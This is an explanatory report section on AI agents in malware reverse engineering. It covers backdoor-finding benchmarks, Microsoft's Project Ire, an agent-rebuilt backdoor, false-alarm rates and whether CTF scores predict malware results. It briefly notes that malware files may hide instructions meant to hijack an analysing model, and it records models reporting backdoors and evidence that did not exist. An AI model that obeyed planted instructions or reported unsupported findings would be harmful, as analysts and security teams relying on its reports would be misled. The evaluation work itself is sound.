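
Deason and colleagues also tested older models, since they finished their research before Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out. Reasoning models such as o3 did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that developers hadn't trained them to reason about security data, which may have changed since. The reports are also too long for some small models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) omits the malware questions because a full prompt can run to 128,000 tokens, while its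 models were trained on sequences of at most 8,000.

Models in this test never see the program. They read a sandbox's report, which already contains much of the analysis, so a low score doesn't show that a model is bad at reverse engineering. Deason and colleagues made a shortened version of the reports that keeps the sandbox's verdict, its threat score, the name of the malware family and a list of attack techniques. Models did about as well with the shortened reports as with the full ones. A model could therefore do well on this test and still be unable to analyze a packed file that does nothing in the sandbox.

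Deason and colleagues warn against using the scores to predict accuracy in production. They think the test can still show which of two models reasons better about security data, which is a more modest and more plausible use.

### Finding a backdoor in working software

According to VirusTotal (2025), the decompiled code of an Apple program is often too long for even the largest models to take in, and processing all of it would be too slow and expensive for a service that handles so many files. Its software therefore gives Google's Gemini only the program's entry points, important calls to outside code, relevant strings and summaries of some functions. Gemini is unlikely to notice a malicious function that this selection leaves out.

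An agent with reverse engineering tools can choose what to read. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents choose. The team, at the company Quesma, built a benchmark called BinaryAudit with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They added backdoors by hand to open-source programs, including the web server lighttpd and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to devices on a local network. They gave the agent only the compiled program, along with Ghidra, the similar tool Radare2 and some standard utilities.

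In most tasks, the agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function containing it. Requiring the address makes a lucky guess unlikely, since many of the programs have hundreds or thousands of functions. In a few tasks, the agent received three programs and had to say which ones contained backdoors, without locating them. This was no easier, although Grabowski and colleagues had expected it to be. Some programs had no backdoor, to test how often agents raise false alarms.

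In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, Gemini 3 Pro found 44%, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. Across the models, 28% of answers on clean programs reported a backdoor or another problem that didn't exist. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the approach was not ready for production, although they were surprised that it worked at all.

In one successful test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in less than five minutes. The researchers had changed the web server lighttpd so that anyone who sent it a request with a certain hidden header could run commands on the server. The model first searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text and found nothing. It then narrowed the search by listing the outside functions that each library calls, and noticed that one library calls `popen`, which runs a command. It traced the call to a function named `li_check_debug_header`,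 decompiled that function and confirmed that the main program used it.

The function's name helped considerably. Claude described a "debug header" function that calls `popen` as a classic backdoor pattern before reading the code. An attacker probably wouldn't leave such a name in place, so this success doesn't show that Claude would have found the backdoor in a file without function names.

The failure on dnsmasq is more worrying. When a device joins a network, it sends a message with numbered options, and the researchers' backdoor ran any text in option 224 as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran a command, but concluded that this was probably normal because dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs scripts. It moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from, and the task had no flag to give it a reason to go back.

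Models also invented evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reported that one server ran the value of a time setting as a command, and called this "a clear backdoor disguised as a legitimate configuration option". The source code shows that the server reads the value as a number and never runs it.

By November 2026, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, covered 33 tasks and 26 models. The highest score was still 49%:

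| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | Not shown here |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, "xhigh" reasoning | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, "xhigh" reasoning | 18% | Not shown here |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% | Not shown here |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | Not shown here |

More reasoning raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 9% to 46%. The order of the top three means little, because even if all 33 tasks tested detection, the 95% interval around 49% would run from about 33% to 65%. The leaderboard's record dates from February 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic released the models that solved most of SRE-Bench, so the newest models could probably score well above 49%.

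BinaryAudit's tasks are easy in some respects. One of its creators calls them "entry level" in a Hacker News discussion. Another participant predicts that the success rate would fall to zero if the attacker hid the names and scrambled the strings. Nobody tested that prediction on BinaryAudit, but it looks too pessimistic for newer agents, given GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench's protected programs.

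BinaryAudit also leaves out Go, the language of most of the BRICKSTORM samples. When the researchers tried a 50-megabyte web server written in Go, Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and produced incorrect data, while the commercial tool IDA Pro took five minutes and produced usable code. They excluded such programs so that the scores would measure the agents and not the tools. The exclusion is sensible for a benchmark, but security teams have to analyze malware in whatever language the attacker chose.

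Searching for a backdoor differs from analysing typical malware because a backdoored web server is almost all legitimate code, with perhaps a dozen malicious lines, while a remote-access tool may be entirely malicious. The 49% result is therefore better evidence of how well agents would check a supplier's software for tampering than of how well they would analyse typical malware.

An analyst who has found malicious code still has to explain how it works. AgentRE-Bench tests part of this by requiring structured answers about its malware-like programs. Software can grade these answers, which resemble what an analyst would put in a report. But the benchmark has only 13 small programs, so it is more useful as an example of how a good test could be designed than as a measure of performance on real malware.

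### Rebuilding a real backdoor

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Intezer claimed that AI agents had rebuilt the source code of a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a family of backdoors that Cisco Talos attributes to the group Turla. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* describes the work, in which the agents also rebuilt the Slack chat application and Apple's Finder. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work through OpenAI's Codex agent, with Kimi K3 in three other roles.

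The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code. Intezer compiled them and compared the result with the original:

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 291,840 bytes | 296,960 bytes |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |
| Calls to outside code | Same list | Same list |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two programs, matched 1,034 of the original's functions and rated the pair 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers call this "a statement about shape". BinDiff compares features such as how a function branches and which other functions it calls. Two functions can share all of these features and still behave differently.

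The toy crackme from the first section, which XORs each character with 0x5A and accepts "ctf", shows how. Suppose an agent rebuilds it with one wrong digit, 0x5B:

```
0x39 ^ 0x5B = 0x62 = b
0x2E ^ 0x5B = 0x75 = u
0x3C ^ 0x5B = 0x67 = g
```

The rebuilt program has the same loop, branches and calls as the original, but it rejects "ctf" and accepts "bug". In a backdoor, the same error could garble every hidden server address.

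Library code may also make the match look better than it is. The 1,072 functions average fewer than three of the 3,100 lines each, so many of them probably came from the compiler's standard library and not from the agents. Such code tends to match whenever two programs use the same compiler. Comparing only the functions that the malware's author wrote would be more informative.

Intezer checked behaviour separately, using software that translated each rebuilt function and its original into Binary Ninja's intermediate language, a readable form of machine code, and compared the two. This should catch a wrong constant like the one above. Help Net Security describes the procedure but doesn't report how many functions passed, so the published figures support a claim about structure but don't prove that the behaviour is identical. A further test would be to run both programs on the same inputs,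 as one participant in Votipka and colleagues' study did with the Blowfish cipher.

Even so, rebuilding a whole backdoor requires an agent to handle every part of it, including code that would never run in a sandbox. But the result covers only one sample and comes from Intezer, which sells malware analysis and did not publish how long the work took or what it cost.

### Judging files that nobody has classified

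Microsoft's Project Ire comes closest to what malware analysts do in triage. The agent receives a file with no information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (August 2025), automated tools first identify the file type and the parts worth examining. The system then uses angr and Ghidra to map how the program's code fits together, and a language model calls further tools to summarise the important functions. Each result goes into a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. Finally, the agent produces a report and a verdict.

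Microsoft scored the verdicts on precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the agent flags. Microsoft reported all the figures except those in the last row, which are calculated from the others.

| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Where the files came from | A public list of drivers that attackers use, and Windows Update | Nearly 4,000 files waiting for expert review |
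| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Harmless files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Share of files that were malicious | About half | About 50% to 60% |

The driver test was the easier one. The malicious drivers came from a public database, so the language model's training data may have included information about some of them. The drivers from Windows Update may also look different from the others in ways unrelated to malice.

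The hard files were created after the models' training ended, so no solution to them could have been published before then. Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify them. If 55% of the 4,000 files were malicious, Ire correctly flagged about 570, missed about 1,630 and raised about 70 false alarms. Its "malicious" verdicts would therefore have been fairly reliable, but its "benign" verdicts would have been of little use to an analyst.

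The 26% recall was on malware that had defeated every other automated tool, so Ire wouldn't necessarily miss three quarters of all malware. Even that recall could be useful, and the models available in August 2025 were much weaker than today's.

Microsoft has since published a single case in more detail. *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (June 2026) describes a 253-kilobyte backdoor that only one of 72 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged when Microsoft's researchers picked it up. Ire analysed it in one run, with decompiler-based tools and no background information, and classified it as malicious. Ire's report described how the backdoor installs itself, how it restarts after a reboot, and the format of the messages it exchanges with its server. These details matched what the security company Acronis had published about other samples of the LOTUSLITE family.

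The file also contained two details that could mislead an analysis. One function's name suggested that it controlled a network driver, but it actually changed the setting that restarts the backdoor. Ire called the name suspicious but did not claim that the program intercepts network traffic. The file also included the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which names a known hacking group. Ire made no claim about who wrote the malware. Microsoft's researchers note that text like this could bias a model's verdict, whether or not the author planted it for that purpose.

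Of these results, this one comes closest to a full malware report, but it is a weak test of accuracy. Microsoft's researchers had looked for a file that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so they already expected it to be malicious, and they chose which case to publish. They also identified the malware family themselves by comparing the two reports. Ire's precision and recall in 2026 remain unknown.

### Why a few false alarms can swamp an analyst

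About half the files in Microsoft's tests were malicious. On most computers, the share is tiny, which changes what an alert means. Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious, with an agent that detects 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
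| All files | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts (1.8%) are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, finding those 90 takes nearly 850 hours. The agent is as accurate as before, but there are so many harmless files that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the malware.

Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. At 0.001%, the agent in the example would raise about one false alarm, and 90 of 91 alerts would be real. A benchmark like BinaryAudit can't show that a model is this reliable. GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms, but even a run of 30 clean programs with no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Ruling out a rate above 0.001% would take hundreds of thousands of clean files.

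If the agent were run twice and the second run's mistakes were independent of the first's, 81 of the about 331 files flagged both times would be malicious, or 24%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a harmless program that looks suspicious once will often look suspicious again.

An agent makes more sense later in the process, after cheaper tools have removed most harmless files. Microsoft's hard files had already been filtered this way, and a false-alarm rate of 4% was tolerable at that stage. If an agent had the same recall and false-alarm rate on the 100,000 files in the example, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. Ordinary harmless files might cause fewer false alarms than files that Microsoft's tools could not classify, but the rate would still have to be much lower.

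### How practitioners check an agent's findings

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) notes that analysts increasingly rely on AI assistants built into decompilers. Bukhteyev, who works for the security company Check Point, reports in *Generative AI for Reverse Engineering* (2025) that AI cut days of work on the XLoader malware to hours. XLoader hides its code under several layers of encryption with different keys and decrypts it only as it runs. The time saving is a practitioner's estimate, with no controlled comparison.

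Some findings are easy to check. If an agent writes a script to decrypt hidden text, the analyst can run it and see whether the output is readable. That check isn't enough for XLoader, which hides its real server addresses among dozens of fakes. A script could decrypt every address correctly without showing the analyst which ones to block.

Running a script that a model wrote to unpack malware may be dangerous. Gen Digital's *AI malware unpacking* describes a system in which a model translates a malicious program's unpacking code into Python. Before running the translation, the system checks that it contains only approved operations, imports and calls. The company's researchers worry that the model might make ordinary errors or be hijacked by instructions that a malware author hid in the file. The check protects the analyst's computer, but it doesn't show that the translation is correct.

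Successful demonstrations also need checking. *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to*, from the security company Quarkslab, describes a customer who declared obfuscation finished because a model had taken apart one of their protected libraries and recovered its hidden strings. Quarkslab's researchers spent a couple of weeks testing the claim by asking agents to recover hidden strings from increasingly protected programs. They judged that the customer was not right, but "not entirely wrong either". Even when an agent recovers the correct string, it may not have done so in the way it describes.

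To catch unsupported claims, Microsoft's Project Ire can call a validator that compares the claims in a report with the chain of evidence and with statements from human experts. In one example Microsoft published, Ire analysed a program that disables antivirus software and mistook one of its functions for a defence against debuggers. The validator flagged the claim as unsupported, and it appears in the final report as unconfirmed. The "malicious" verdict was still correct because it rested on other functions.

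Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that Ire had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be correct. He considers a detailed record of the agent's reasoning essential for investigating such disagreements.

Such a record is especially useful when an agent reports that a file is clean. An analyst can check a reported backdoor by opening the function at the address the agent gives, but checking a clean verdict could require reanalysing the whole program. The log at least shows which functions the agent never opened and which it opened but dismissed as harmless, like the one in dnsmasq.

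## Do results on challenges predict results on malware?

A security team that reads a model's score on reversing challenges may want to infer three different things about malware:

- Level: a model that solves 90% of the puzzles will also succeed on about 90% of the malware.
- Rank: the model that does better on puzzles will also do better on malware.
- Screening: a model that fails the puzzles can't be good at malware.

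Challenge results might predict how models rank on malware, how well each model performs on it, or which models will fail, and they can predict one of these without predicting another. If every model did exactly half as well on malware as on puzzles, the puzzles would rank the models correctly but overstate each model's performance on malware by a factor of two. A team choosing between two products needs only the ranking, but a team that plans to let an agent clear files without review needs to know how well it performs on malware. An evaluator who starts with cheap puzzles and skips the expensive malware test for models that fail them needs failure on puzzles to predict failure on malware.

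### What a direct test would require

A direct test would run the same models, with the same harness and budget, on reversing challenges and on malware that experts had already analysed. If the conditions differed, they could account for any difference in scores between the challenges and the malware, as they seem to for GPT-5.6 Sol's two very different scores on SRE-Bench.

To test whether a model succeeds as often on malware as on challenges, the evaluator needs comparable measures of success. If half the files in a malware test are malicious, random guessing will classify about half the files correctly, but it will almost never produce a challenge's password. The evaluator could instead ask for a working script in both cases, such as a keygen for the challenges and an address extractor for the malware.

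Testing whether models rank in the same order on challenges and malware requires many models as well as many tasks. To test whether challenges can screen out models that can't analyze malware, the evaluator must also give malware to the models that failed the challenges. If only the models that passed are tested on malware, the evaluator can't tell how many capable models were screened out.

None of the evaluations described so far meets these conditions. An agent called BinREx may come closest. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers evaluated it on a set of 72 tasks called BinREval, on other benchmarks, in a human study and on malware in industrial use. To test whether models rank the same on benchmarks and malware, a project like this would have to run several models inside the agent and score each on both.

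Research in neighbouring fields gives reasons to doubt that results on challenges predict results on malware. Spence and colleagues write that benchmarks made of CTF-style challenges or toy programs fail to predict how agents perform on real targets. They cite ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, and BountyBench, which covers attack and defence on real systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that an agent's performance on individual steps doesn't reliably predict whether it can carry out a whole attack. Malware analysis also chains many steps together, so the same could be true there. But breaking into a network is a different job from explaining a file, and challenge scores could predict performance on one better than on the other.

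### Models with results of both kinds

A few models have published results on both puzzles and malicious code, though never under matching conditions:

| Model | Puzzles | Malware or hidden malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 12 generated crackmes (CrackMeBench) | 2% of malware variants fully solved (SRE-Bench) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 20 versions of one crackme (Elastic Security Labs) | 49% of backdoors found (BinaryAudit) |
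| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.8% of challenges (Reveree) | 37% of backdoors found (BinaryAudit) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% of challenges (Reveree) | 2% of backdoors found, or 18% with "xhigh" reasoning (BinaryAudit) |

GPT-5.5 is the only model that appears in both David and Gervais's crackme results and the first SRE-Bench malware tests. Its success rate was 92% on the crackmes and 2% on the malware, even though the malware tests had a far longer time limit, so its crackme score was a poor predictor of its malware score.

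The comparison doesn't show why the score fell. SRE-Bench's malware programs are far larger than the crackmes and often protected, and a full solution has six parts. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 earned about 5% of the available malware points, so strict marking explains little of the gap.

Spence and colleagues' compression experiment is a cleaner test of whether score levels can be predicted, because the kind of task and the build settings stayed the same while the program changed. Sol and GPT-5.5 both had perfect scores on the small private program but scored 88% and 38% on the large one, so no single conversion factor would have predicted both results. The programs were compressors, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about malware, but it is hard to see why results on malware would be more predictable.

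Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are weak evidence about whether a model's rank on Reveree predicts its rank on BinaryAudit. The two models nearly tied on Reveree, about three challenges apart, but were far apart on BinaryAudit. Much of that gap comes from GPT-5.4's reasoning setting. BinaryAudit has 33 tasks, so the rest of the gap could be due to chance.

### Does the order of the models carry over?

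SRE-Bench allows a partial test of whether models that rank higher on challenges also rank higher on malware, because each model attempted several kinds of program in the same harness. Its network-protocol programs resemble its malware programs in size, secrecy and protection far more than a crackme does, though they aren't puzzles. If the models rank differently on protocols and malware, there is less reason to expect their ranking on puzzles to hold for malware.

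In the first tests, the models' ranking largely carried over from protocols to malware, though the sample was small and every score fell. According to Vals AI's figures, Sol scored highest on protocols, followed by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2. The order on malware was the same, except that Opus 5 tied with GPT-5.5, and Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero.

Spence and colleagues later added three models. The table gives the average number of tasks solved, out of six, in runs that produced a graded result with safeguards on:

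| Model | Protocol | Place | Malware | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.88 | 1 | 2.06 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.84 | 2 | 5.72 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.05 | 3 | 0.19 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.00 | 4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.59 | 5 | 0.45 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 6 | 0.31 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.58 | 7 | 0.00 | 7= |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.00 | 7= |

The rank correlation between these eight models' results on protocols and on malware is 0.80, where 1 means the two orderings are identical, around 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The same two models are strongest on both, and the same two are weakest. The order changes more in the middle, where Fable 5.1 drops from third on protocols to sixth on malware and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash climbs from fifth to third. But only about a quarter of a task separates third place from sixth on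 malware, so chance could easily have changed their order.

### What general ability would produce

A correlation of 0.80 may reflect general ability and have little to do with reverse engineering. Some models are better than others at nearly everything, including following long instructions, writing code and keeping track of what they have tried. A set of school maths problems might also rank Sol above GLM-5.2. Protocol and malware scores could therefore rise together even if the two tasks shared no skill beyond general ability.

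Partial correlation is a way to check for this. It estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal general ability:

```
partial r = (r_pm − r_pg × r_mg) / √( (1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_mg²) )
```

Suppose puzzle scores and malware scores correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.9 with general ability. The partial correlation between puzzle and malware scores, controlling for general ability, is (0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about −0.05. Among equally able models, the puzzle score would be almost useless for predicting the malware score.

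If models that score higher on CTF challenges are usually better at analyzing malware, the score is useful to a buyer, who may not care whether general ability explains both. The explanation matters when something changes the CTF score without changing general ability. For example, a developer could train a model on thousands of CTF solutions and raise its score much more than its skill with malware. The explanation also matters when comparing leading models, because their general abilities are too similar to predict much of the difference in their skill with malware.

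In SRE-Bench's one comparison of this kind, five OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with safeguards off and no budget limit: Sol, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. This time, their ranking on protocols largely reversed on malware. Mythos 5.1 fell from first to last and GPT-5.6 Cyber from second to fourth, while Opus 5.5 rose from last to second. The rank correlation between the two categories is −0.7.

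That result doesn't show that skill with protocols makes a model worse at malware. All five models solved between 90% and 98% of the protocol variants, so their order depends on small differences, while their malware scores ran from 8% to 88%. A test that nearly every model passes can't predict which of them will do well on something harder, and neither can a saturated set of puzzles. The models also ran in two different harnesses, one for each developer.

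### How little five models can prove

Both correlations come from very few models. The usual way to put a 95% confidence interval around a correlation is to convert it to a value called z, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of models, and convert the ends back. For a correlation of 0.8 among five models:

```
z      = ½ × ln( (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) ) = 1.099
margin = 1.96 / √(5 − 3)                 = 1.386
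z runs from −0.287 to 2.485
r runs from −0.28 to 0.99
```

The data could fit an almost perfect relationship, no relationship, or a mildly negative one. The method is only approximate for rank correlations, but it gives a fair idea of the uncertainty. The eight public models also have a correlation of 0.80, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.96. The five models without safeguards have a correlation of −0.7, with an interval from about −0.98 to 0.48.

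If the true correlation between challenge and malware results is about 0.8, an evaluator would need seven models to get a confidence interval that excludes zero, and 16 to get one that excludes everything below 0.5. These numbers assume that the models are independent, but several come from the same developer and probably share training data and methods, so 16 models may provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

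Testing each model on more tasks would make its score more precise, which would separate near-ties such as those in the middle of the malware ranking. But each model is one point on the graph, so testing five models on a thousand malware samples would still give only five points.

### Evidence from human contestants

People have competed in reversing contests for much longer than language models have, so it would help to know whether good contestants make good analysts. Votipka and colleagues found that experienced reverse engineers follow similar steps on practice challenges and on malware, but didn't compare people's contest results with the quality of their work. Mantovani and colleagues used only puzzles in their experiment.

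An employer could run the missing comparison by having its analysts enter a contest and asking senior staff to grade the analysts' malware reports without knowing the contest results. But if the company hired these analysts because they did well in contests, they will all be strong contestants, and the link between contest results and report grades will look weaker than it would among all applicants.

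A study by researchers from EURECOM, Arizona State University and the University of Padua, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, offers some indirect evidence. They gave 48 people two CTF-style programs of 427 and 461 lines. One imitates a server that compresses and encrypts its messages, and the other is an encrypted file manager. Participants could use the decompiler IDA Pro but couldn't run the programs. They had to explain in writing how to obtain the flag, and each explanation could earn up to eight points.

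Half of the participants called themselves experts and reported about six years of experience on average. The others called themselves novices and reported about two. Experts averaged 4.79 points and novices 3.12. The researchers present these as scores without help from a language model, but they match the averages in the paper's summary table for all explanations, with and without help, so the real unaided gap may be different. Experience still seems to go with better results on such programs, which mildly supports using puzzles to test people. This is far from enough to show that a high score predicts good malware reports.

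Each participant could use a language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on one of the two programs, chosen at random. The researchers measured performance in points per minute. Experts gained little from using a model, but novices improved by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 points per minute to 0.07, which made their performance statistically indistinguishable from the experts'.

Averages hide differences in how much the models helped experts. With a model's help, experts worked through well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, much faster, but they spent several times as long on two functions with custom algorithms. Malware contains both kinds of code, and the custom parts are often what an analyst most needs to explain. The models also led three participants to report a security flaw that didn't exist, and these participants spent more than three times as long as average on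 the functions involved. In malware analysis, a false finding like this could end up in a report.

The study therefore shows that a language model can help beginners understand small, unprotected programs faster. It doesn't show that beginners with a model can analyse malware as well as experts, because none of the programs was malicious, packed or obfuscated, and nobody had to decide whether a file was dangerous. The models are also old now. If a novice with a model can match an expert's pace, though, contest results are weaker evidence of what contestants can do alone.

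### The same score, reached differently

Doria and colleagues later gave the same two programs to nine models working alone. Each model analysed each program five times through IDA Pro, again without running it, and GPT-5.1 marked the explanations on seven points. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human participants on both programs, meaning that the researchers could statistically rule out that the model's average was more than one point below the humans'. This is better evidence than failing to find a difference, which can simply mean that the sample was too small.

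The models may have had an advantage, because the NDSS paper describes the solutions to both programs and could have been in their training data. Doria and colleagues also recorded what the agents did. The strong agents jumped around the program, collected as much code as they could and rarely went back, a habit the researchers call "greedy fetching". People moved between neighbouring functions and kept returning to code they had already seen.

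An agent can collect everything from a program with 26 functions, but larger programs may exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the decompiled code exceeded even a million-token limit in 1.9% to 39.1% of cases, depending on the group of programs. Disassembled code took about twice as many tokens.

Results from human contestants are weaker evidence about agents than about other people. If people who do well in contests also do well at malware analysis, one reason might be that they learn to navigate a program, keep notes and revise their theories, which they also need for large files. An agent that gets the same score by reading the entire puzzle hasn't shown those skills. It may have them, or it may find another way to cope with large programs, as Astra's results on SRE-Bench suggest, but its puzzle score doesn't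 show whether it can do either.

### When a low score is reassuring

Screening models requires less of a test than measuring their level of skill or ranking them. It requires only that models that are good at analyzing malware almost never fail the challenges. This sounds plausible, since an agent that can't find a password in a 30-line program seems unlikely to work out how a backdoor operates.

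Failing a puzzle test is weaker evidence that a model can't analyse malware well if the test harness is poor. Suppose that 10 of 50 models can analyse malware well, and that a puzzle test passes 9 of them and 10 of the other 40. Of the 31 models that fail, one (3%) is capable. If a poor harness causes 6 of the 10 capable models to fail, and the other 40 get the same results as before, then 6 of the 36 models that fail (17%) are capable.

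Evaluators underestimated GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF until Turtayev and colleagues improved the harness. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* finds that, on every benchmark it reviews, putting a model into an agent harness makes a bigger difference than moving to the next generation of model. Doria and colleagues found that the weaker, openly available models improved substantially when given a program's complete decompiled code at the start, so some of their earlier failures came from trouble finding the code, not only understanding it.

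Reasoning effort can matter even more. In OpenAI's tests on SRE-Bench, Sol solved 5.8% of the variants at medium effort. An evaluator who tested it only at that setting might have put it in the same class as GPT-5.5. Astra did well even at its lowest setting, so testing only at medium effort would have hidden Sol's ability but not Astra's.

Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. In the public SRE-Bench tests, Astra fully solved 149 of the 181 runs that produced a graded result, or 82%. Another 81 runs produced no result, largely because the model refused on safety grounds. Counting all of those as failures would lower the score to 57% and understate what the model can do.

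However, few of the failed runs that Benkraouda and colleagues studied succeeded after modest increases in budget and effort. Each time an evaluator gives a model a better chance and it still fails, the low score becomes stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

The difficulty of the puzzles also matters, because a model that fails one harder than most malware may still be able to analyze most malware. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all seven of the most heavily obfuscated versions of Elastic Security Labs' crackme, yet it shared the highest score on BinaryAudit, where the programs weren't obfuscated. Failing easy puzzles is better evidence that a model would struggle with malware, particularly if, according to its logs, the agent opened the right function and misread it.

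A low score is most convincing as evidence that a model would do poorly on malware when the challenges are easy, the model has run at full effort in more than one good harness, and refusals can't explain the failures. Even then, the result applies only to the model and tools tested. A security team that rejects an agent for a low score should retest it when either changes.
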